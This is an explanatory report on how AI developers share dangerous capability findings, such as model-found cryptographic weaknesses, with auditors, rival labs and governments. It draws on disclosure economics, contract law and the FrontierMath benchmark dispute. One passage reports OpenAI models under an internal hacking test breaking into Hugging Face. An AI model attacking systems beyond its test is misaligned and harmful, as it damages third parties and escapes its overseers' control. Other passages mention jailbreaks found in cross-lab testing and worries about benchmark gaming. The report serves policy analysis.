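# Securing Agreements on Sharing Dangerous AI Capability Findings

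## What a dangerous capability finding is and why sharing it cannot be undone

AI developers test their models before release, partly to learn whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding flaws in widely used software or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. If it can, that knowledge, along with any accompanying detail, is a *finding*. The developer, as *holder* of the finding, then has to decide whom to tell. A *recipient*, such as an auditor, a partner lab or a government, may be able to check the result or repair what the model can break. The holder will usually want promises about what the recipient does with the knowledge, but such promises are hard to secure, mainly because sharing knowledge cannot be undone.

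### A disclosure in 2026

While testing unreleased models in the months before December 2026, researchers at two American AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and had since consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to replace the affected methods with "post-quantum" ones, which use different mathematics and should also withstand quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

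*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had informed the US government of their findings. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and intelligence officials worried that China might steal it. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that only small, tightly defined teams do such research and that they coordinate closely with the NSA. The AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), treats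 the joint statement as a sign that the research continues.

The labs wanted defenders to have time. No AI company can make banks and browser makers change their cryptography, but they all take a warning from the NSA seriously. The agency issued one on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected, though VandeHei reports that all three welcomed it. The two sides agreed that new cryptography was needed but disagreed, at least for a time, about whether the research should go on. The labs had some say in the timing of the announcement but evidently did not control it.

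### The layers of a finding

A holder can usually choose how much of a finding to share, because a finding has several layers that do different amounts of harm in the wrong hands. The outermost layer is the fact that the capability exists. The second is how strong the capability is, and the third is how the developer measured it, which covers the tasks, scoring and test conditions. The fourth is elicitation, the way the developer drew the capability out of the model, which covers the prompts, tools, extra training and amount of computing used. The innermost layer is the dangerous output itself, such as a working attack on a piece of software or a laboratory protocol.

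An earlier result shows the layers in a case where the holder could safely be open. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message) then under evaluation as a future standard. The existence layer is that a model can find mathematical flaws in encryption methods, as opposed to programming errors in the software that applies them. For the strength layer, Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and, for the smallest test version of HAWK, cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of roughly 67 million. The choice of target also helped measure the model's ability, because HAWK had survived two years of expert review and the model was unlikely to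 be repeating a known attack. The output was the attack itself, which Anthropic published because no system in use depended on HAWK.

Recipients need different layers, as the following table sets out.

| Layer | Auditor | Partner lab | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it |
| Strength | Needs it, as the claim to check | Needs enough to judge urgency | Needs it, to choose a response |
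| Measurement | Needs all of it | Needs it, to run the same test on its own models | Needs enough to trust the result |
| Elicitation | Often needs it, since a poorly prompted model looks safer than it is | Wants it for safety testing, and could use it to catch up | Seldom needs it |
| Dangerous output | Sometimes needs a sample as proof | Needs it only if its own systems are exposed | Needs it when someone must repair the target |

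*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar limit on what developers share with governments. Developers would give a government office a full account of the tests they ran, the results, the safeguards they plan and the computing they used. They would leave out the model's architecture, its training data and the training and fine-tuning techniques, which the paper describes as commercially sensitive and worth stealing. The paper adds that agencies should not collect any insights into how to achieve a capability. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) similarly divides the layers of information by audience. A company could state publicly that its security is adequate, but tell only trusted bodies, such as its home government, which security level it has reached.

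In practice, the layers are harder to keep apart. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, and Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports the agency's statement that developers frequently supply models with the safety guardrails stripped back. An evaluator with such a model can work out the inner layers unaided, even if the written report omits them. Results are also hard to report alone, because a score means little to a reader who does not know what it took to reach it. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 essay written for a team that evaluates AI models, argues for publishing test results, along with details of how the tested system was built where the two are hard to separate.

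The holder also gets different things in return from different recipients. An auditor can make the holder's claims about its own model credible to people who would otherwise have only the company's word. A partner lab can share its own findings. A government can do things a company has no authority to do. O'Brien and colleagues mention ordering tests of similar models, asking DNA-synthesis companies to screen their orders, and using intelligence agencies to learn whether a foreign actor has the same capability.

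### Three promises

Holders ask recipients for three kinds of assurance. A *promise of silence* commits the recipient to not passing the finding on. A *promise of restricted use* commits it to using the finding only for agreed purposes, such as improving safeguards. A *promise of action* commits it to doing something in return, such as paying, fixing a flaw, delaying a release or sharing its own findings.

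Written arrangements tend to cover the first two. O'Brien and colleagues suggest information-sharing agreements between developers and US agencies. These would bind an agency to keep the information secure and confidential, to guard it against disclosure to third parties, including the developer's competitors, and to use it only as the agreement specifies, "to the extent this is legally feasible". The guarantees don't include a promise to act, so an agency could honour every term and do nothing about the danger.

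A recipient may also be unable to keep a finding secret and repair the weakness it describes, because the repair draws attention to the weakness. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December 2026, the day after the NSA's warning, that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography. Neither lab had named the methods it found weak, but anyone watching what large companies hurried to replace could make a reasonable guess. A holder that wants both secrecy and repair has to accept some leakage.

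### Voluntary sharing and incident reporting

Promises of this kind depend on the holder having a choice about whether to share. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to exchange safety information for listed uses only. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, usually voluntary, runs in several directions, and concerns harm that has not yet happened. Incident reporting starts when an event meets set criteria, and the company then reports to an authority, generally because the law requires it. A company under that duty cannot bargain with the report, because it must file it whatever the authority does next.

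Incidents also differ from findings because someone else often already knows about them. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Hugging Face had detected and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. OpenAI could add an explanation, but it could not have kept the event secret. Disclosing an incident can still share a capability finding, as OpenAI did when it published partly to show what models could now do.

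The Frontier Model Forum warns that if taking part in a sharing forum triggers reporting duties, companies will sensibly say less there. Its members have an interest in light regulation, but the incentive it describes is real. As of September 2026, the US arrangement for testing models before release was voluntary. A June 2026 executive order asks developers for access up to 30 days before release, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that the testing framework is confidential and that neither side has to publish results or even say whether a company took part. American developers can therefore largely negotiate the terms on which they talk to their government about a capability that has not yet hurt anyone.

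### Arrow's disclosure paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the central difficulty of such negotiations in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they see it, but once they have seen it, they have it and need not pay. Economists call this the *disclosure paradox*.

Suppose a finding is worth *v* to the recipient, which has agreed to pay a smaller price *p*. Once it has the finding, the recipient ends up with *v* − *p* if it pays and *v* if it refuses, because the holder cannot take information back. Refusing is better by *p*, however valuable the finding is. If the finding were a machine, the holder could take it back, leaving a recipient that refused with 0, so the recipient would pay. The same reasoning applies if *p* is the profit a partner lab gives up by not using what it has learned, or the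 burden on a government of making a repair it would rather postpone.

Arrow saw that the problem would disappear if the seller could keep property rights in the use of the information. Patents partly provide such rights for inventions, but a patent publishes the invention, and the holder of a dangerous finding is trying to prevent publication. Sharing a dangerous finding is harder than Arrow's case in two other ways. The recipient has to keep to the agreement for months or years, while Arrow's buyer only has to make one payment. A recipient that leaks a method for breaking encryption also harms people outside the agreement, not just the holder, and compensating the holder would not help them.

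The paradox also creates a problem for the recipient. A government that promises silence before it knows the subject may discover that it has agreed to withhold something it has a duty to publish. A rival lab may discover that it already knew most of the finding, and then it cannot easily show that its later work does not derive from the holder's disclosure. Both have good reason to ask to see the finding before they agree, but the holder cannot undo the disclosure once they have seen it.

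### Why knowledge cannot be returned

Irreversibility has four separate causes, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

A researcher who has read how a lab elicited a dangerous capability remembers the idea and takes it to their next project and employer, without meaning to break a promise and perhaps without noticing.

A file can be copied any number of times at almost no cost. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice it, whereas the owner of a stolen machine would notice it was missing.

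A recipient also cannot prove that it has deleted a finding, though it could easily prove that it has one by producing the document. Wiping a disk in front of witnesses shows only that one disk is empty. To show that no other copy exists, the recipient would have to allow inspection of every place where one might be, including private devices and people's memories.

Finally, conclusions outlast the material that led to them. If the NSA destroyed every page the labs had sent it, its warning would still stand and companies would keep replacing their cryptography. Unlike the other three causes, this one is partly what the holder wants, because a recipient that drew no conclusions would fix nothing. The holder wants the recipient to conclude "replace this method" but not "attack it this way", and no procedure for returning documents can remove only the second conclusion. Even if a machine inspects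 a finding and then deletes it, the machine's verdict remains.

### Three hard cases

The holder of a model can revoke access to it, but the recipient keeps what it has already learned. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 offered little resistance to simulated requests for help with terrorist attacks and bioweapons, and OpenAI found that Claude models were more prone to certain jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Either company could then have ended the other's access, which would have prevented further questions, but the other would have kept every answer it had. Revocation still has some value because it limits what more the recipient can learn and leaves the holder with future access to offer.

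The mere news that something is possible is even harder to contain, and it can be worth a great deal to a competitor, who learns that the search is worth paying for and where to look. Small clues can give such news away, as happened with Anthropic's other cryptographic result of the season. In November 2026 the company privately sent several cryptographers its work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, recounts that when a review group of respected cryptographers put up a website promising a statement, onlookers took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. Someone with knowledge of the paper also posted a hash of its title, a string computed from the title that anyone could use to check a guess. (The poster was the cryptographer Nadim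 Kobeissi according to The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026), and Charles Hoskinson according to thezvi.) By the next morning others had matched the hash to the title. A specialist could have learned a good deal from the title, because it named the kind of algorithm, its speed and the structures it attacked.

The result turned out to be harmless at the key sizes people use. The weaknesses that the labs had reported privately are different, and the same reasoning justifies withholding their discovery dates, since a date would help a rival work out which generation of model had been strong enough to find them. This worry is limited, though, because two labs made their discoveries independently, which suggests that others were likely to follow with or without a hint. The joint statement relies on this point, citing the cryptographer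 Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. A leak still cannot be undone when others are close to the same discovery, but it does less harm.

A finding can also stop being dangerous as it ages. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and, as Birch reports, withdrew the scheme, so the attack no longer has a worthwhile target. Whether other findings become harmless depends on what remains exposed after the repair. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, a practice usually called "Harvest Now Decrypt Later", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains. New cryptography can't protect messages that adversaries have already recorded, so a method for breaking the old cryptography stays dangerous for as long as the recorded secrets matter. The layers of a finding also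 age at different speeds. The attack on HAWK is no longer useful, but whatever Anthropic learned about getting a model to find such attacks applies to the next scheme.

### When knowledge itself is the hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Because the information is true, the danger can't be removed by correcting it. Several of his types closely match the layers of a finding. A *data hazard* comes from specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. Dangerous outputs and detailed elicitation methods belong here. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that creates risk even without the details, such as the idea that a fission reaction could power a weapon.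 The existence layer can be dangerous in this way. With an *attention hazard*, the facts are already available, and the harm comes from directing people to the ones that matter. A holder's visible alarm can do that, as can a government's sudden interest in one form of encryption.

Withholding a finding is not necessarily safer than sharing it. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions and that policy responds to demonstrated capabilities. It also argues that the people pushing AI forward fastest already know what the models can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else. The essay estimates that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times the harm from speeding up progress, but calls this a wild guess. The argument is strong for sharing methods of measurement and the outer layers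 of a finding (that a capability exists and how strong it is). It was not meant to cover a working attack on deployed encryption, where the people best placed to use the information include those who would do harm with it.

Secrecy can also do harm, as the weeks around the cryptography disclosures showed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared as investors tried to interpret warnings that gave almost no detail. In The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), Kobeissi, who had read the lattice paper early, asked why people like him had to reassure the public that cryptocurrencies were unaffected. When warnings give so little detail, people guess, and their guesses may do more damage than disclosing the outer layers of the finding would have done.

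### Does knowing a rival's capability make a race more dangerous?

When the recipient is a competitor, even the strength of a capability is sensitive, because the competitor can learn from it whether it is ahead or behind. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this effect in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

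Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by *d*. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's. This is worthwhile if *s* − *d* exceeds (1 − *e*)*s*, the value to the runner-up of letting the leader win. That condition simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is *d*/*e* (or 1, if *d*/*e* is larger). With a lead of *d* = 0.2 and enmity of *e* = 0.5, that level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80 percent. Armstrong and his co-authors compared this with races in which teams know only their own capability, or not even that, and found that more knowledge generally meant more danger.

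*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, qualifies this result by modelling races in which a small lead improves a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing victory. In these races, teams that learn they are close compete harder and cut more corners, while teams that learn they are far apart relax, because the one behind has little chance of winning. The added competition between close teams tends to outweigh the relaxation when a small lead nearly decides the race, and Armstrong's model is the extreme case. On this account, the holder of a finding should hesitate most before sharing it with a partner lab that is nearly level with it.

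Both models treat capability purely as speed, but a finding can also warn of danger. A lab that learns its next AI system may be able to break encryption has a reason to slow down. Leaders have sometimes judged that informing a rival served their own interest. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. It could do so because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Capability findings are rarely so easy to separate from sensitive information. The paper notes that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities themselves involve national security information,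 which a cooperating rival could learn along with the safety lesson.

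## Why a promise made before disclosure may not be kept after it

A recipient makes its promises while it still wants the holder's information, but has to keep them after it has that information. By then its interests can have changed, even if its character has not. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, call this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that people cannot credibly commit to not exploiting information after they learn it. A holder that expects this may decide not to disclose the information to anyone.

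### The argument for staying silent

The holder's reasoning has five premises:

1. Sharing a finding is useful only if the recipient learns it.
2. The recipient cannot unlearn it.
3. Once it has the finding, the recipient gains more by breaking its promise than by keeping it.
4. A breach is hard to detect and hard to prove.
5. The penalties for a proven breach have a ceiling.

If all five are true, the recipient will break its promise. The holder can predict this, so it is better off keeping the finding to itself.

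*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) shows that Arrow's disclosure paradox still holds when a seller can reveal just part of an invention. The buyer can take any part that is revealed without paying, so the seller reveals nothing, even though a sale could have left both better off. The paper also cites Dushnitsky and Shaver's 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups looking for investors, which found that many deals never form because the founder fears imitation.

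Each premise has exceptions, and each remedy for the problem works mainly by making one premise false.

Some recipients can do their part without learning much about the finding. A bank needs a warning it trusts before it replaces its encryption, but it doesn't need to know how the attack works. An auditor that has to verify the attack does need to know, unless the holder can prove the result without revealing the method.

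Unlike people, who cannot forget on request, a program can delete what it has read. Schlegel and Sun add that the program's owner could keep a hidden copy unless the technology prevents it.

Whether a recipient gains from breaking a promise depends on who it is and what it promised. Suppose the finding is a way to break a weak form of encryption. A government whose own networks rely on that encryption would lose a great deal from a leak, so it will probably keep a promise not to reveal the method. But it may be strongly tempted to read other countries' messages with it, which would break a promise to restrict its use.

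Leaks often come to light, and a holder that told only one recipient will know whom to suspect. Misuse inside the recipient's organization is much harder to detect. Even a public leak may be hard to trace if several parties had the finding or if more than one lab discovered it independently, as happened with the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026.

Penalties for breaking a promise can also come from outside the courts. An auditor caught leaking would lose its other clients, and a lab's partners might stop sharing findings with it. These losses can exceed any damages if the recipient cares more about its future dealings than about this one finding.

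| Premise | Remedies that attack it |
|---|---|
| The recipient must learn the finding | Proof without disclosure |
| It cannot unlearn it | Inspection by a machine that forgets |
| It gains by breaking its promise | Payment for compliance; disclosure in stages; escrow that releases the finding only after the recipient has acted |
| A breach is hard to detect and prove | Access records, test material kept back from the recipient, protection for whistleblowers |
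| Penalties have a ceiling | Deposits, exclusion from future sharing, law |

### A worked example

Suppose a holder is deciding whether to tell a partner lab about a finding. The units are arbitrary, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Recipient | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure, promise kept | 10 | 4 |
| Disclosure, promise broken | 16 | −8 |

The recipient gets 16 by breaking the promise and 10 by keeping it, so the temptation is 6. If nothing else restrains the recipient, it will break the promise, so the holder discloses nothing and both get 0. The recipient loses the 10 it would have got by keeping the promise, which is more than the holder loses. A recipient that intends to behave well therefore has a strong reason to look for a way to bind itself to its promise.

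In practice the holder will be unsure whether the recipient will comply. If *q* is the chance of compliance, the expected value of disclosure to the holder is 4*q* − 8(1 − *q*), or 12*q* − 8. The holder therefore expects to lose by disclosing if *q* is below two thirds, and at even odds the expected loss is 2.

If the recipient incurs a penalty *F* when someone detects a breach, and detection has probability *d*, breaking the promise is worth 16 − *dF* and keeping it is worth 10. The recipient complies if *F* is at least 6/*d*. When detection is certain, a penalty of 6 is enough. The penalty must be at least 30 when the detection probability is 0.2, nearly twice the 16 the recipient gets from the breach, and at least 120 when it is 0.05.

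The holder's threshold also depends on the value of staying silent, which the example sets at 0. If a danger is growing while defenders remain unaware of it, silence might be worth −5 to the holder. Disclosure is then worthwhile when 12*q* − 8 is at least −5, so a one-in-four chance of compliance is enough. This may be partly why Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses even though they had little control over what it did next.

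Harm to outsiders raises the threshold. Suppose a breach would do 100 units of damage to people outside the agreement, and the holder counts that damage as its own. The holder should then disclose only if the chance of compliance is above 96 percent. A holder that counts only its own losses will share dangerous findings too readily.

### Hold-up and incomplete contracts

A recipient can exploit the holder without clearly breaking a promise, by reopening the terms once the holder has disclosed. Economists call this hold-up. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) illustrates it with a power station that builds next to a coal mine. The two sign a long contract for coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. The contract allows the mine to deliver coal full of ash, and the mine can demand a high price for anything better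 because the station cannot cheaply bring coal from elsewhere. A cautious station would foresee this and might build midway between several mines, despite the higher transport costs.

The contract in this story is *incomplete*, meaning it does not settle what happens in every situation. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory on such gaps. In their model, two firms sign a contract, each makes an investment suited to the relationship, and they then learn which decisions matter. The decisions are too complex to describe at the start, and a court cannot verify the benefits afterwards. Whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in any situation the contract does not cover, a power Grossman and Hart call a residual right of control.

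Disclosing a finding is like building next to the mine, because it cannot be undone. The contract will have gaps too. A partner lab may promise to use a finding only "to improve safety", then use it to train a model that is both more resistant to attacks and more capable. It may promise to share "comparable" findings in return, then decide that none of its own are comparable. In each case the recipient controls the people and computers involved, so it can do whatever the contract does not rule out.

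Renegotiation does not protect the holder. Once the recipient has the finding, it can threaten to use it freely unless the holder pays. Misuse would gain the recipient 6 and lose the holder 12, so both prefer a payment between those amounts to misuse. If they settle on 9, the recipient ends with 19 and the holder with −5. Even at the minimum payment of 6, the holder ends with −2 and would have done better to stay silent. Grossman and Hart reach the same conclusion about investments. The parties bargain efficiently afterwards, but the damage is done earlier, when someone who expects the bargaining invests too little. They assume that the renegotiated terms are enforceable. The holder's position is worse in this respect, because a holder that pays to prevent secret misuse may only be getting another promise it cannot check.

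Stephenson and colleagues give a historical case of hold-up by a government. John Harrison, an eighteenth-century English clockmaker, built a timekeeper accurate enough for sailors to find their longitude. Once he had shown it to the officials in charge of a large public reward, they kept changing the conditions for winning it. He received his money only after decades of dispute and George III's intervention.

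Hart's usual solution is ownership. If the power station buys the mine, it can order cleaner coal. Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990 to many assets and many workers, and concluded that people whose skills are indispensable should own the assets they work with. Ownership works poorly for findings. An AI developer could buy the firm that audits it, but the auditor's word is valuable because the auditor is independent, and no developer can buy a government. Hart also notes that owning the mine would be worth little if its manager were irreplaceable, because the manager could then hold up the new owner for better terms. Control over a finding lies largely with the people who remember it, and buying their employer does not transfer that control.

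### What a non-disclosure agreement can do

The usual legal instrument is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the recipient promises to keep information confidential and, often, to use it only for a stated purpose. If the recipient breaks it, the holder can ask a court for damages (money for its loss) or an injunction (an order to do something or to stop). An injunction can be valuable when the holder learns of a planned publication in time. An NDA also helps honest recipients, because their staff can learn from it what is confidential and who may see it.

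Damages are a weak deterrent when most breaches go unnoticed. Courts generally try to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. In the example, damages would be 12, the difference between the holder's 4 and −8. With a detection probability of 0.2, the recipient expects to pay only 2.4 and gains 6. Damages of 12 would deter it only if it expected to be caught at least half the time. A contractual penalty of 30 may not help, because American courts usually refuse to enforce sums far above the likely loss.

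Trade-secret law allows larger penalties. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a court add up to twice the ordinary damages if the misuse was wilful and malicious. That could bring the total to 36, enough to deter the recipient in the example. But the holder would have to prove wilfulness and malice, and because the act permits independent discovery, a rival lab could claim that its own researchers had the same idea. If only half of the detected breaches lead to a successful case, the necessary penalty doubles to 60.

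A promise to limit how disclosed information is used is the hardest for an NDA to protect. Stephenson and colleagues observe that the owner would in effect have to monitor every possible use of the information. If a lab applies a rival's elicitation method in its own research, the evidence is mainly in the lab's own records, and the rival needs some evidence of misuse before a court will order the lab to produce them. Strict enforcement can also punish innocent parties, such as a lab that was already working on the same problem.

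Damages also deter less when the recipient has few assets. A small auditing firm with assets worth 5 cannot pay more than 5, whatever a court awards. The temptation is 6, so damages could not deter the firm even if detection were certain. Insurance would help compensate the holder, but it could weaken the deterrent further by moving the cost to the insurer.

An NDA is even less effective against catastrophic harm. If a leaked method helps someone cause an epidemic, the loss may exceed any company's assets, and most victims will have had no contract with the recipient. An injunction can then stop the recipient from disclosing the method again, but everyone who has copied it will still have it.

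### When an employee changes jobs

Holders also face the risk that someone who reads a finding will later move to a competitor. Some American courts have addressed this through the doctrine of *inevitable disclosure*, under which a former employer can obtain an injunction against someone who has not yet misused its secrets, if the new job would make it almost impossible to avoid using them.

The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew its plans for sports drinks and iced teas, accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which owned the competing brands Gatorade and Snapple. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but had not promised to stay away from competitors. A federal appeals court upheld an order keeping him out of the new job for about five months because it thought he could hardly make decisions for Quaker without relying on what he knew.

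The doctrine is based on the fact that people cannot unlearn things, but it gives AI developers little protection. A California appeals court rejected it in 2002, and many leading AI developers are in California, where agreements not to work for a competitor are also generally void. The Defend Trade Secrets Act bars federal courts from restricting someone's employment merely because of what the person knows. There is a good case for these limits, because without them a researcher who had read a dangerous finding might be unable to work in AI safety anywhere else, and experienced people would avoid the work.

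A holder can get some of the same protection through a contract with the recipient that names the few people who may read the finding and keeps them off capability research for a fixed period. This restricts how the recipient assigns its own staff, but they remain free to resign, and the contract doesn't restrict those who do.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, provides a rare public example of a promise of restricted use. Its solutions are not dangerous, but a developer that has them could secretly train a model on them and get an inflated score. The research group Epoch AI introduced the test in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, when the previous best was 2 percent. Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day.

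The full terms came out in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models, but it could not give the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

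No written term barring OpenAI from training on the problems is publicly known. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu described a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on them. Epoch's promise of silence, however, was written into its contract, which barred it from naming OpenAI as its funder or revealing OpenAI's access until around o3's launch. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed NDAs, and many did not know who would see their work. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

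Readers quickly found weaknesses in the spoken promise. One of the contributing mathematicians asked how anyone could check even a written version, and added that people often fail to notice what they are training on. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could refrain from training on the problems and still test many versions of a model on them, keeping whichever changes raised the score. Whether that would break the agreement depends on what the two sides meant by "training", and they published no definition.

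The economist Paul Romer doubted that concern for its reputation would keep OpenAI honest. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, had written that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its score. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* argues in reply that in a market where one firm may end up with everything, a lie has to last only until the firm has an unbeatable lead. Romer also thought the 50 problems were a poor check, because OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve them, and he predicted that Epoch would never get to assess OpenAI's models independently.

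That last prediction was too pessimistic. Epoch has since tested several OpenAI models, and it had access to GPT-5.4 before release. It also obtained better terms for Tier 4, a harder set it added in 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions, and that Epoch kept the other 20 problems and their solutions to itself. Withholding the problems meets Romer's objection, since no one can pay a mathematician to solve a problem they have not seen. In Tiers 1–3, the original set, OpenAI still had all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237.

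If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it had. The following scores come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problem set | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held out the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
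| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had never seen. On Tiers 1–3 they did worse on the held-out problems, but Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. These results are evidence against large-scale training on the answers, but the sets are too small to rule out a smaller advantage. By a rough calculation, chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 15 percentage points on Tiers 1–3 and nearly 30 on Tier 4. The held-out problems also cannot reveal the misuse that commenters feared most, which was OpenAI using the problems it had to choose better training methods. That would have improved its models' performance on the held-out problems too.

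Comparing OpenAI's own scores with Epoch's would not settle the matter either. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the scores can differ because of the software around the model, the amount of computing power or the selection of problems.

OpenAI's access did have a benefit. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), OpenAI found more errors in the problems than it had expected, and Epoch then ran an independent audit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the resulting version, which dealt with errors in 42 percent of the problems. OpenAI kept its exclusive access to part of the set.

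By September 2026 the promise had little left to protect, because AI models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once. 量子位 gives scores of 97.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 90.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access, so a model can evidently do very well without the answers. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke its promise, but nobody outside the company can confirm that OpenAI kept it.

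Epoch has since relied less on promises. For a later collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* commits the organization to offering its answer-checking programs on uniform terms, with no exclusive access. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős test uses 68 problems that were unsolved when the test was released, so there were no solutions to hand over. Holders of dangerous findings can adopt uniform terms more easily than they can avoid having answers to hand over, because the finding they share is itself the answer.

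### When the holder misleads the recipient

Recipients take a risk too, since the holder may exaggerate, leave things out or lie. A developer might overstate a capability to impress investors or to persuade a government to act against its competitors. It might understate one to avoid restrictions on a release. A leading lab could also gain by making a rival feel too far behind to compete hard.

A disclosure can exaggerate a capability even if its numbers are accurate. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI systems learn in unfamiliar environments. It used special software that rival developers could not use, and scored 62.7 percent with the test's standard software. Both scores are genuine, but a recipient that saw only one would misjudge what the model can do when others use it.

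Omissions can be harder to spot. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that developers announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. Readers cannot work out a success rate, and often do not know the number of attempts or the cost. The same problem applies to dangerous capabilities. A model that produces a working attack in one of three attempts calls for a different response from one that needs 3,000, even if the holder shows the recipient the same attack.

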